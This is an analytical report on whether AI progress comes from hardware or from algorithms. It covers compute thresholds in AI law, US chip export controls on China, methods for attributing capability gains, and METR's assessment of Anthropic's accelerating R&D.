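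Some dangers, however, depend on an absolute level of capability, and the largest companies' lead doesn't protect against them. The New York law defines catastrophic risk partly as expert-level help in making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A model that can give such help remains dangerous even when better models exist. Ho points out that shortly after frontier models can help novices develop bioweapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. If a capability first appears in a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the compute needed to reproduce it falls below the American thresholds after about 3.1 years at g = 3, 1.5 years at g = 10 and 10 months at g = 60. Distillation shortens this period but also makes it more likely that a large, regulated model has the capability first. The thresholds give governments a period, whose length depends on g, in which they know about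 a capability that few others can reproduce.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025, ETO AGORA's copy of the statute), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary. Starting in January 2028, New York's regulator will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to New York's law. At g = 10, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when that law comes into effect will take 10^25 by the time the first report is due.

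The European Commission can act faster, because Article 51 empowers it to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". So far the pressure has been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

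Raising and lowering the threshold both have drawbacks. A higher threshold keeps the list of regulated models short and focused on the frontier, but raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 loses as much coverage as a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which takes a year at g = 10. Lowering the threshold to keep covering a fixed capability would, at the same rate, mean going from 10^25 to 10^22 in three years. By then it would cover a great many university projects and small firms, most of them harmless.

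This is why defenders of thresholds propose a more limited role for them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using evaluations to determine what the developer has to do. They consider compute better suited to this filtering than the alternatives, partly because a developer knows how much a model will use before training begins. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, counters that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly, and that the thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk.

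When a compute threshold is used as a filter, it may flag a harmless model, which gives the developer some unnecessary work, but the evaluation corrects the error. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is never evaluated. As better algorithms reduce the compute that dangerous models need, the threshold misses more of them. Hooker's criticism therefore applies most strongly to models from behind the frontier, while Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds holds up well for the leading companies.

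A model can already outperform GPT-4 while staying below the compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under half the European threshold and a twenty-sixth of the American ones. In Scher's data, it scores 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4, the leading model when EU negotiators were settling on 10^25. The index favours recent models because it includes tasks that nobody trained for in 2023, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

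The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. California and New York define frontier models by compute, so a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^26 operations does not qualify there, however capable it is.

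## Do chip export controls still hold rivals back if progress comes from algorithms?

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which developers to watch, and export controls to try to keep foreign rivals from getting chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American companies now have far more computing power than Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. This is possible because a shortage of chips limits some activities much more than others.

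### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. This year it loosened its policy towards China and then tightened it.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused export licences for advanced chips, a policy called a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now allows case-by-case decisions on chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must stay under a limit on memory bandwidth and score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", which is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score well above that limit.

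The exporter must also show that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers, that the exports will not delay any American order, and that the Chinese buyer screens its remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Chips made abroad therefore enter the United States before going to China, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25% duty on imports of such chips when they don't serve the American build-out.

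Few H200 chips went to China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

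The November change concerns rented chips. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Both figures exceed the 880,000 that Huawei will produce this year.

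Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence for chips going to any data centre that they know will supply a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 750 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

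| Transaction | American policy |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker chips, exported from the US to users in China | Case by case, with the January conditions |
| More powerful chips to China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent more than about 750 H100s' worth to Chinese companies | Licence required, case by case |
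| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, except for American-owned companies whose suppliers file reports |

The bureau added the five countries in the last row because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. The November rule also formally ended President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that was never enforced. This removed a control on exporting model weights (a trained model's parameters).

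### How large the compute gap is

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus, one of China's largest AI data centres. From satellite images, Cottier and Bye identified four finished buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, three of them in operation. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together equal 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site (interval 3% to 13%).

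Electricity explains only part of the difference. According to Epoch AI, Horinger's running buildings have about 170 megawatts for their computers, 18% of what Colossus 2 has. Each megawatt at Horinger also yields less than half as much computing as at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

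The gap between the countries as a whole is smaller. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Huawei's output this year is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, but China also has foreign chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counted 790,000 Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before a 2023 ban. It projected another 1.9 million weaker ones, designed to comply with the controls, for 2024 and 2025.

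Licensing decisions could change these ratios quickly. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls.

### The largest training run

Chips limit the largest model a company can train, but the limit on what that model can do keeps moving. Wang estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. A simple calculation shows why the lag can be so short. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, whose own compute grows by a factor of h each year, while g is again the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The follower then reaches the leader's present capability after

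t = ln R / ln (g × h) years

The table assumes that the follower's compute doubles every year (h = 2), as Huawei's chip shipments nearly did in 2026. It also assumes that both sides use the same share of their compute for their largest run. Software progress is twice as fast in the last column as in the middle one.

| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Lag at g = 3 | Lag at g = 10 | Lag at g = 100 |
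|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Wang's national estimate) | 13 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 14 (Colossus 2 against Horinger) | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 25 (Nvidia's output against Huawei's) | 22 months | 13 months | 7 months |

At a catch-up rate of 10, a seven-to-one compute advantage gives a lag of eight months, which is within Wang's range. This match supports the formula only roughly, because none of its inputs are known well. But it shows that a short lag isn't evidence that the compute gap is small or that the controls have no effect.

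Tighter controls would lengthen the lag only modestly in this calculation. Halving China's compute would double R, which would add just under three months to the lag at g = 10 and about a month and a half at g = 100.

As with thresholds, faster algorithmic progress weakens export controls more as a way to delay a particular dangerous ability than as a way to keep American models ahead. A follower with the same algorithms and a seventh of the compute still has only a seventh of the effective compute. During an acceleration, a four-month lead can also represent as much progress as an eight-month lead did before.

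Rivals also have to obtain the algorithms. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, lists three American resources that helped Chinese developers stay close: smuggled chips, rented chips, and the outputs of American models, which they used for distillation. In November, Washington and the American companies acted against all three, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow to about nine months.

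DeepSeek, Zhipu and other Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, so anyone anywhere can download them. A buyer the United States would never license to train a frontier model therefore needs only enough chips to run one.

### Experiments and copies

Original research depends on chips differently than catching up does, because a company that can't copy a method has to find it by experiment. In the simple model introduced earlier, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^a × compute^b. If both sides have equally good human researchers, the side with seven times the compute progresses 7^b times as fast. METR's two sets of guesses imply a b of about 0.7 or, if the exponents again sum to 0.9, about 0.35. The American side would then find new algorithms about two to four times as fast as its rivals.

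The advantage grows once AI systems do the research, because they run on chips too. Seven times the compute then means seven times as many artificial researchers and experiments, so the exponents for the two add together. If they sum to 0.9, progress would be nearly six times as fast. Parrack also argues that as AI improves, a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower. On this account, export controls matter more in a software-led acceleration, at least for rivals that have to make the discoveries themselves.

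The follower could shrink the advantage by learning what worked elsewhere, which would save it experiments. Any one American company's advantage could also be smaller than the national ratio, because American compute is divided among several rivals and much of it serves customers. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not.

The new limit on rented chips probably affects experiments less than large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in about five months. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group linked to work as one, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected providers. Scattered chips are poorly suited to one enormous run, but the company could use them to test many small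 ideas separately or to serve users.

Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can work at once. Better algorithms let each chip run more copies, but if two countries have the same algorithms, the one with a seventh of the compute can still run only about a seventh as many AI programmers, analysts or hackers of equal quality. A government that wants to limit how widely a rival can use AI in its economy or armed forces therefore keeps most of its leverage whether progress comes from hardware or software.

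Huawei is more competitive in running models than in training them. When a model writes an answer, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips this year because they need scarce high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will be a version with slower memory, better suited to reading a prompt than to writing the reply.

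Chinese developers are already using Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run inference for popular models and are starting to be used for training. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. These cases show that Chinese hardware works for frontier-style models, but the shortage remains.

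### Tighter, looser or layered controls

In a CSIS paper, Barath Harithas argues that the United States should widen the compute gap by restricting China's supply of chips while expanding its own. He thinks national totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can concentrate enough chips to match an American one. Harithas thought China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips and might keep pace at 300,000 to 500,000. The Chinese site at Horinger has reached 100,000, counting chips rather than computing power. But American sites have moved on to the equivalent of a million H100s, and no known Chinese site is close. The satellite evidence isn't conclusive, because Harithas warns that China could hide a large cluster in an industrial area, such as among aluminium smelters.

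This case is strong if hardware leads, because the minimum compute for a frontier model keeps rising. If software leads, the concentration argument works against the controls, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips one Chinese developer needs. Harithas concedes that breakthroughs in compute-efficient algorithms would make the controls less relevant, and expects China to look for such breakthroughs. The controls themselves give China more reason to seek them.

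Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that strict controls made sense if superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) was close and only the best chips could produce it. Otherwise, it argues, the controls push American firms out of the world's largest chip market and hand it to Chinese suppliers. The February article relies on signs that AI progress had reached a plateau.

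AI has kept advancing rapidly since then, so the main premise was wrong. Brookings also treats smaller gains from larger models as slower progress overall, which doesn't follow if gains come from better methods. In a software-led acceleration, Brookings would be partly right that controls cannot keep China from building capable models, but wrong to infer that there is little urgency. Its commercial point still holds, but must be weighed against the risk that selling chips to a rival would let it run more experiments and more copies of its models when these matter most.

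Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that chips won't be a permanent chokepoint, citing DeepSeek, which built a competitive model cheaply despite the controls. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with seven times as many chips. The paper recommends adding compute thresholds, limits on who can query a model and how much, and identity checks for cloud customers. A rival would find it harder to get around all of these than any one.

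Combining several controls makes sense whether software or hardware drives AI progress, but some controls will stay effective longer than others. Thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. Checks on cloud customers and queries keep working for models that stay on a company's servers, and the November rule adds a control of this kind. None of these controls covers a downloaded model running on Huawei chips in China.

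*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes a different criticism, that compute is a poor proxy for the danger of AI weapons. Ukraine's armed forces use small models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a system that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by intent and demonstrated effects, and testing systems for these directly.

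The weapons in their examples never needed a frontier cluster, so the examples hold whether progress comes from hardware or algorithms. Better algorithms also let small systems do more. But the criticism is weaker against controls meant to limit automated research or large numbers of AI agents, because both need a great deal of compute.

### From chip suppliers to host countries

When progress depends on new chips, the countries in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, can influence it. If progress comes from algorithms on installed chips, these countries can still stop the stock of chips from growing, but that matters less. At the recent rates given earlier, a complete halt in deliveries would cut the yearly growth of effective compute from 12.6-fold to 3-fold. If AI researchers had raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, the halt would cut growth from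 42-fold to tenfold. Both estimates assume that the halt doesn't slow the search for algorithms, though it probably would. An acceleration lasting less than a year could be over before the missing deliveries made much difference.

Leverage moves to the governments that can give orders to the leading developers, mainly the United States and then China, which is some months behind. Dutch officials can withhold lithography machines, but they can't ask an American company what its research agents are working on, as American officials might be able to. Parrack thinks that if the export controls hold, the compute advantage could even let the United States slow its most advanced development without losing its lead.

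The November rule gives the United States leverage over how chips are used abroad, as well as over their delivery. A data centre that starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived must then get a licence, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Malaysia and Brazil physically control the data centres on their territory, but an operator there that defies Washington risks losing its future supply of chips. That threat is weakest for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

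Allied governments have reason to worry about depending on decisions made elsewhere. Chatham House advises them to diversify their digital infrastructure and to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Data centres at home would let an allied country run many copies of a model and give it some bargaining power, but they would not give it the newest algorithms.

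If progress comes from algorithms, part of the leverage passes to the managers of a few AI companies rather than to any state. These managers decide how many chips go to research instead of customers, which discoveries to publish and when to release a model. A company that moves a third of its chips from serving customers to running experiments can multiply its research compute within days. It needs no export licence to do this, and supplier countries have no shipment to block.

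## How can anyone tell whether hardware or software caused a gain?

When a company shifts chips from customers to research, outsiders may notice only a better model some months later, and they have to work out why it is better. Part of the gain may come from a bigger final training run and part from better methods. The better methods could in turn come from new staff, AI systems that do research, or more chips for experiments. Researchers can use two established techniques, growth accounting and ablation, to separate the effect of the training run from that of the methods. The best evidence on what produced the methods comes from one company, which kept most of it secret.

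### Growth accounting

Economists explain a country's growth by measuring how much capital and labour it added, working out how much extra output these should have yielded, and crediting the rest to productivity. They call this remainder the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way:

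1. They choose a measure of capability, such as an index of benchmark scores, and record how fast it rose.
2. They estimate how fast training compute grew over the same period.
3. They use a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates performance to training compute, to work out how much the extra compute should have raised the score by itself.
4. They credit the remainder to algorithms.

In the earlier equation, E = A × C, we can calculate the growth in algorithmic efficiency (A) by dividing the growth in effective compute (E) by the growth in physical compute (C). If effective compute grew 12.6-fold in a year and physical compute grew 4.2-fold, algorithms improved by a factor of 3. That factor is inferred rather than observed directly, so it depends on the compute estimate. If physical compute really grew fivefold, the factor for algorithms drops to about 2.5. It also includes gains from better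 data, distillation from a stronger model and training aimed at the benchmark, which raise the score without adding much to the compute count.

Growth accounting is more dependable for ruling out a cause than for identifying one. If capabilities start to grow faster while training compute grows at its old pace, bigger training runs can't be the reason. But the method can't show whether the better algorithms came from AI systems, new staff or extra experiments.

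### Ablation

In an ablation, a researcher takes a working training method, removes or replaces one component, and measures how much more compute the altered method needs to get the same result. Hans Gundlach and six colleagues did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in four steps:

1. They built a small modern transformer and set a target for how well it should predict text.
2. They changed one component at a time, such as the way the network represents word order or the rule that adjusts its parameters, and trained the model until it reached the target.
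3. They divided the compute that the older version needed by the compute that the newer version needed. A ratio of 2 means that the innovation halves the compute.
4. They changed several components together to see whether the gains multiply.

Most innovations had ratios below 2. Multiplying the individual ratios, including one for the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a predicted combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate progress.

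To account for innovations they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues then used other researchers' estimates for data, for how models split up text, and for "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each word. The total gain was still only about 76-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had used growth accounting to estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, about 290 times as much.

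To find the missing gains, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage of an early transformer over an LSTM reached 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule multiplied this by 3.7 and the remaining innovations by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The older estimate is still 6.5 times larger, and better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

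### When a method's value depends on scale

If a method helps large training runs more than small ones, the split between hardware and software depends on which one an analyst counts first. Suppose a new method has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 100 in a run of 10^22 FLOP. A company that moves from the old method at 10^20 FLOP to the new one at 10^22 FLOP raises its effective compute from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, a 10,000-fold gain.

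An analyst who counts the new method first credits it with a factor of 10 and the larger run with 1,000, which makes software's share of the gain 25% on a log scale. An analyst who counts the larger run first credits each with a factor of 100, which makes software's share 50%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ in how they assign an extra factor of 10 that the company gained only because it had both the method and the chips for the larger run. Each analyst credits that factor to whichever change is counted second.

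Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it was new in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became crucial once models were large, but an ablation on a small model would have shown almost no benefit.

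The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered whether newer algorithms scale better, but found the effect negligible in data on past models and left it out. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are more direct evidence, because in the historical data better methods and larger compute budgets arrived together. But the experiments are very small, so applying their results to 2023 compute budgets requires a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two scaling curves by 25% in either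 direction and still found that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain. The experiments don't cover better data or the reasoning methods of the past two years, which matter most for judging an acceleration now.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows what an extreme dependence on scale would mean for automated research, using a different equation:

E = min(A, C) × C

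Better algorithms now raise effective compute only until A equals C. After that, new discoveries don't help until the company has a larger training run to use them in, so a software-led acceleration would stall. However, the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their budgets were growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find other kinds of methods.

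### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders normally apply these techniques to published models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead used Anthropic's internal records to assess whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies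 give it access to models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR also had scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use those models. It compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
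|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making roughly two years of progress at its old rate in one year. The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

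METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The newest internal models point the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate that excluded them was about 1.7.

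METR then looked for the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and growth accounting is reliable for this kind of check. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had removed a day or two of coding from each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

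Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this made METR's work harder to check but argued the details could help other companies go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

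METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 was the same improvement arriving later.

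This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered at first, and it could also explain why Anthropic's earlier progress looks slow. It fits less well with METR's belief that AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for that belief were redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. The published evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much of it AI caused.

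### R&D compute as a rival explanation

Ruling out training compute leaves most of a developer's research computing unexamined, since final training runs take only a small part of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably increased the rest as AI made its researchers more productive. The argument uses the simple model of software progress introduced earlier, with specific exponents:

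speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Labour here means effective labour, which AI can increase without any hiring. In Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt describes a fourfold increase as AI help that a company would value as much as having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast.

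If AI doubles effective labour, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test on it. In this model, the value of one more chip is proportional to (labour / R&D compute)^0.55, so doubling labour raises that value by 46%. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should keep adding chips until R&D compute has doubled too, which restores the original ratio of labour to compute.

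Progress is then 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2 times as fast. On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 0.8 × 55% = 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help, 0.8 × 45% = 36% to R&D compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

Several assumptions would move the result back towards METR's figure. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists the main ones:

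- Extra compute may get more expensive as a company uses more of it. For AI to earn 80% of the credit that it shares with compute, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling.
- Anthropic may have been slow to move chips to research. AI would reach the same 80% if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Tadepalli finds this implausible a year into the acceleration, because dividing up compute is a central decision at a frontier company.
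- Labour may matter far more than compute, with a split nearer 90 to 10. Tadepalli replies that AI companies spend less on research staff than on R&D compute, which would be strange if staff contributed nine times as much.

The cost of extra compute seems the most serious of these. Anthropic has had to buy expensive short-term compute, and it loses revenue on every chip it diverts from customers. A 2.5-fold rise with each doubling would still be steep.

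AI's share would be even smaller with the exponents from METR's forecasting model, which are about 0.2 for labour and 0.7 for compute. If both inputs again grew by the same factor, AI's direct help would account for about 18% of the acceleration.

The calculation also assumes that METR's 80% includes the effect of extra R&D compute. If METR already counted that effect in the other 20%, dividing the 80% further would count it twice. METR's published statements don't make clear which is true. METR reported no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more.

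R&D compute was already growing before October 2025, and Cotra notes that steady growth in people and compute had roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so only growth above the old trend can explain an acceleration. Tadepalli infers such growth from Anthropic's incentives but gives no figures for what the company did.

One way to test the two accounts is to measure how much AI helps researchers. Cotra reasons that for overall progress to double, software progress must become perhaps two to three times as fast, since training compute did not speed up. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, effective labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If R&D compute rises along with labour, a two- to threefold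 increase in both is enough, before adjusting for the easy ideas running out. A reliable measurement near tenfold would favour METR's account, and one near threefold would favour Tadepalli's.

The employees' own estimate of 12 matches Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a better method. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on a single task with an easily measured result, so it can't show the total benefit of AI. Repeating such tests for every new model on a range of tasks could show how quickly that benefit is growing.

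### The records a regulator would need

Monthly figures for Anthropic's R&D compute since early 2024 would settle much of the dispute. Tadepalli's explanation would fail if compute had stayed on its old trend, and would be largely right if compute had risen above that trend by the same factor as researchers' productivity. A usable split between hardware and software also needs a few other records.

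| Record | What it would show | What METR's assessment had |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute by month and purpose | Whether experiments and AI researchers got more chips than the old trend implied | No published breakdown; Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety |
| Training compute of every model | How much bigger training runs contributed | Internal data, enough to rule this out as the cause |
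| Headcount by role | How much hiring contributed | Headcount data |
| Scores of internal models, by the date staff could first use them | When progress sped up, and which model was helping at the time | Scores and dates, but no access to the unreleased models |
| Controlled tests of AI's help | How much effective labour grew | Informal staff polls; METR ran its pilot separately |

A regulator would want separate compute figures for experiments, final training runs, AI research agents and serving customers, because one company-wide total would hide the relevant change. Research agents need a separate figure because their compute supplies labour rather than experiments. Tadepalli's model doesn't separate these two uses, so an analyst with only a total for R&D compute could count the same chips under both AI labour and hardware.

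Score records have to start well before the acceleration, because starting in a slow period makes any later rise look larger. The scores also have to come from tests on which the newest models still have plenty of room to improve, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A regulator with access to old and new models could run all of them on the same harder tests.

Even complete records wouldn't reveal the exponents. It would help to find cases where a company gave one team more chips for reasons unrelated to how promising its work was, then compare that team's later results with those of similar teams. Only someone with internal data could do this. METR got its access by invitation, and Anthropic decided what to hand over and publish. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company.

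### Which policy each account favours

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because their figures can measure different things. If Anthropic bought extra R&D compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the extra chips, so AI caused the whole 80%. But a government considering a limit on R&D compute needs to know how much faster progress would be with AI's help but without the extra chips.

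The table shows this for a doubling of the rate of progress, with speeds given as multiples of the earlier rate. The calculation uses METR's and Tadepalli's percentages as shares of the logarithm of the speedup. METR's column is based on the assumption that the whole 80% is AI's direct help, and its ranges cover cases where extra R&D compute accounts for anywhere from none to all of the other 20%.

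| Situation | METR's 80% | Tadepalli's 44% and 36% |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help and any extra R&D compute | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AI's help, with R&D compute on its old trend | 1.7 to 2.0 | 1.6 |
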